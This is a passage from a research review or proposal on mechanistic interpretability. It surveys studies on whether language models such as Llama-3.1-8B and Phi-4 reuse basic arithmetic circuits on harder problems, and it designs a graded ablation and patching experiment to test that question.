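
But the rankings could differ even if the model uses the same adder. Changing the numbers' lengths changes the positions of their digits in the text, so attention has to retrieve the digits from different places. The analysis also treats each feed-forward block as a single unit, so it can't show whether the same neurons within a block do the adding. Still, if hard problems happen to contain longer numbers, or put the longer number second, their circuits may differ from those for easy problems for that reason alone.

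Sun also found that circuits became more consistent when Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote a chain of thought, and suspects this is because the models reuse components from step to step. The experiment used questions about sport, so it provides little evidence about calculation.

### Steps in solutions to competition problems

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) study problems as hard as competition mathematics, but with a different kind of primitive. They recorded the activations of Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, and its reasoning version, Phi-4-Reasoning, while the models wrote solutions to AIME problems. They did the same for logic puzzles, finding paths through graphs, and the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

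The researchers sorted the tokens of these solutions into 50 clusters according to the model's activations at layer 17, and labelled the clusters by reading the surrounding text. In the AIME solutions, one cluster appeared where the model solved equations, and another where it checked a claim or considered a different approach. The clusters in the salesperson solutions included one for choosing the nearest city and one for adding up the length of a route.

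The researchers then made vectors from some clusters by averaging the output of 35 attention heads over each cluster's tokens. Adding such a vector to the residual stream should make the model perform the corresponding step more often. The vector for adding up a route made Phi-4 start its first such addition up to 86.5 percent earlier in the text. But the vectors for proposing a route and for choosing the nearest city also made that addition start earlier, by up to 76.0 and 73.6 percent respectively. These figures are the largest effects across several layers and strengths, so they probably overstate the effect of a typical injection.

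Vectors from one task also worked on another. When the researchers injected Phi-4 with vectors for spatial reasoning and for planning the final answer, both taken from AIME solutions, the model proposed more routes in traveling salesperson problems. More of those routes also went to the nearest city at each step, which is typical of Phi-4-Reasoning.

So models may well reuse steps such as planning and checking across hard tasks. But the vectors affect when a model does something, not how it calculates the number, so this is different from the reuse claim as defined here. For route lengths, for instance, the effect was on when the model began adding, not on whether its totals were right. Both tasks were also hard, so the result doesn't show transfer from easy problems to hard ones.

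None of these four studies tests whether models reuse their basic arithmetic circuits to solve hard problems. Feucht and colleagues identify neurons that add, but test them on nothing harder than calendar questions. Kisako and colleagues test word problems, but the models mostly fail them. Sun varies only the numbers, and Lippl and colleagues test AIME problems without isolating calculation. Christ and colleagues did apply an ablation from GSM8K to competition problems, but the ablated model could no longer write a coherent solution, so the experiment could not test its arithmetic.

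### A ladder of difficulty

An experiment that closed this gap would track one circuit across problems ranging from bare sums to competition questions. Every problem would have to contain the same calculation, while the rest of the problem got harder.

| Rung | What the model has read before it writes 260 | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 + 80 + 160 = | Nothing |
| 2 | A long unrelated text, then the same sum | Length of the text |
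| 3 | The sheep problem and its solution, up to the last sum | Wording and steps |
| 4 | The coefficient problem and its solution, up to the last sum | Mathematical content |
| 5 | An AIME problem and a long solution that contains the sum | More content and more steps |
| Control | The Chomp proof | No calculation |

The easiest way to match calculations across levels of difficulty is to start with the hard problems. Researchers collect the model's own correct solutions to these problems, extract the calculations, and then write bare sums and word problems with the same numbers in the same order. They should leave out any calculation whose result already appears earlier in the text, because the model could copy it. About 400 calculations per level would be enough to measure a difference in accuracy between two levels to within about 7 percentage points.

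Each rung also needs a second version in which the solution skips the line with the sum and goes straight to "so the total is". When the sum is written out, the last few tokens are identical on every rung, so it would not be very surprising if the same circuit handled them. Leaving it out tests whether the model still uses that circuit when nothing in the text looks like an exercise. The clusters of Lippl and colleagues might help find places where a model does this on its own.

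The researchers use attribution patching on half of the first rung's sums to find candidates for the circuit, then check the best ones with activation patching. They choose the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness of, say, 0.9 on the other half. They then keep it fixed, because a new search on each rung would always find some circuit, and they would again have to decide how much overlap counts as a lot.

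To test whether the frozen circuit is necessary, the researchers ablate it on every rung, but only at the last token before a result. If a solution has 3,000 tokens and 40 calculations, this affects 40 tokens and leaves the model's reading and writing alone. The replacement values should be averages from the same rung. For comparison, the researchers also ablate several random sets of neurons from the same layers, and the circuit itself at tokens where the model only copies a number. Neither should do much harm.

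To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the researchers keep its normal activations at the last token before the result. They replace the activations of all other parts in the layers that calculate with those from the same solution with different numbers in the sum. If the model still writes 260, the circuit is enough to calculate in that setting. If the circuit is enough on the first rung but not on the fourth, the researchers can check whether the correct numbers still reach it. They should also locate a circuit on the fourth rung and test it on bare sums. Testing in each direction can give different results because a harder problem may need everything that an easy one needs and more.

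The Chomp proof is a hard task with no calculation tokens, so the researchers ablate the circuit at randomly chosen tokens, as many as they ablate in a long solution. In a stricter version, they ablate it at every token. An expert grades the proofs without knowing which ones come from the ablated model.

So far the model has completed existing solutions. It should also solve whole problems while a program ablates the circuit each time the text reaches a calculation. The ablation must be weak enough to leave some accuracy to measure. With all 28 neurons set to zero, Llama-3.1-8B kept about a quarter of its accuracy on bare additions, so it would be expected to keep less than 2 percent of its accuracy on problems with three such calculations. With a weaker ablation, the researchers can compare the share of accuracy the model keeps on whole solutions with the damage curve predicted from the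 matched sums.

The test only works if the model can solve a good share of the problems at the hardest level. Phi-4-Reasoning would therefore be a better subject than Llama-3.1-8B, even though researchers know much more about how Llama adds. Researchers should also set the thresholds before looking at the results, so that they can't change their interpretation of each outcome afterwards.

| Outcome | Verdict |
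|---|---|
| On every rung, the circuit is necessary and sufficient to about the same degree, and the Chomp proof is unharmed | The model reuses its basic arithmetic for these calculations |
| The circuit is necessary on every rung but not sufficient on the harder ones, even when it receives the right numbers | Partial reuse, with additional calculating parts in harder problems |
| The result holds when the sum is written out but not when the solution skips it | The model reuses the circuit only through its chain of thought |
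| Ablation ruins bare sums but not the same sums in harder problems, and no backup takes over | The model calculates separately in harder problems, so the reuse claim is false |
| The circuit works up to the second rung and fails from there on | The wording or content of the problem changes how the model calculates, not the length of the text |
| The Chomp proof suffers about as much as solutions with calculations | The circuit is too general to support a verdict on arithmetic |
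| Single calculations suffer equally on every rung, but whole solutions do much worse than the curve | Reuse is likely, but the ablation also disrupts something that long solutions need |
| Whole solutions do much better than the curve | The model corrects its errors or calculates some results another way |
| The intact model fails most problems on a rung | No verdict for that rung |
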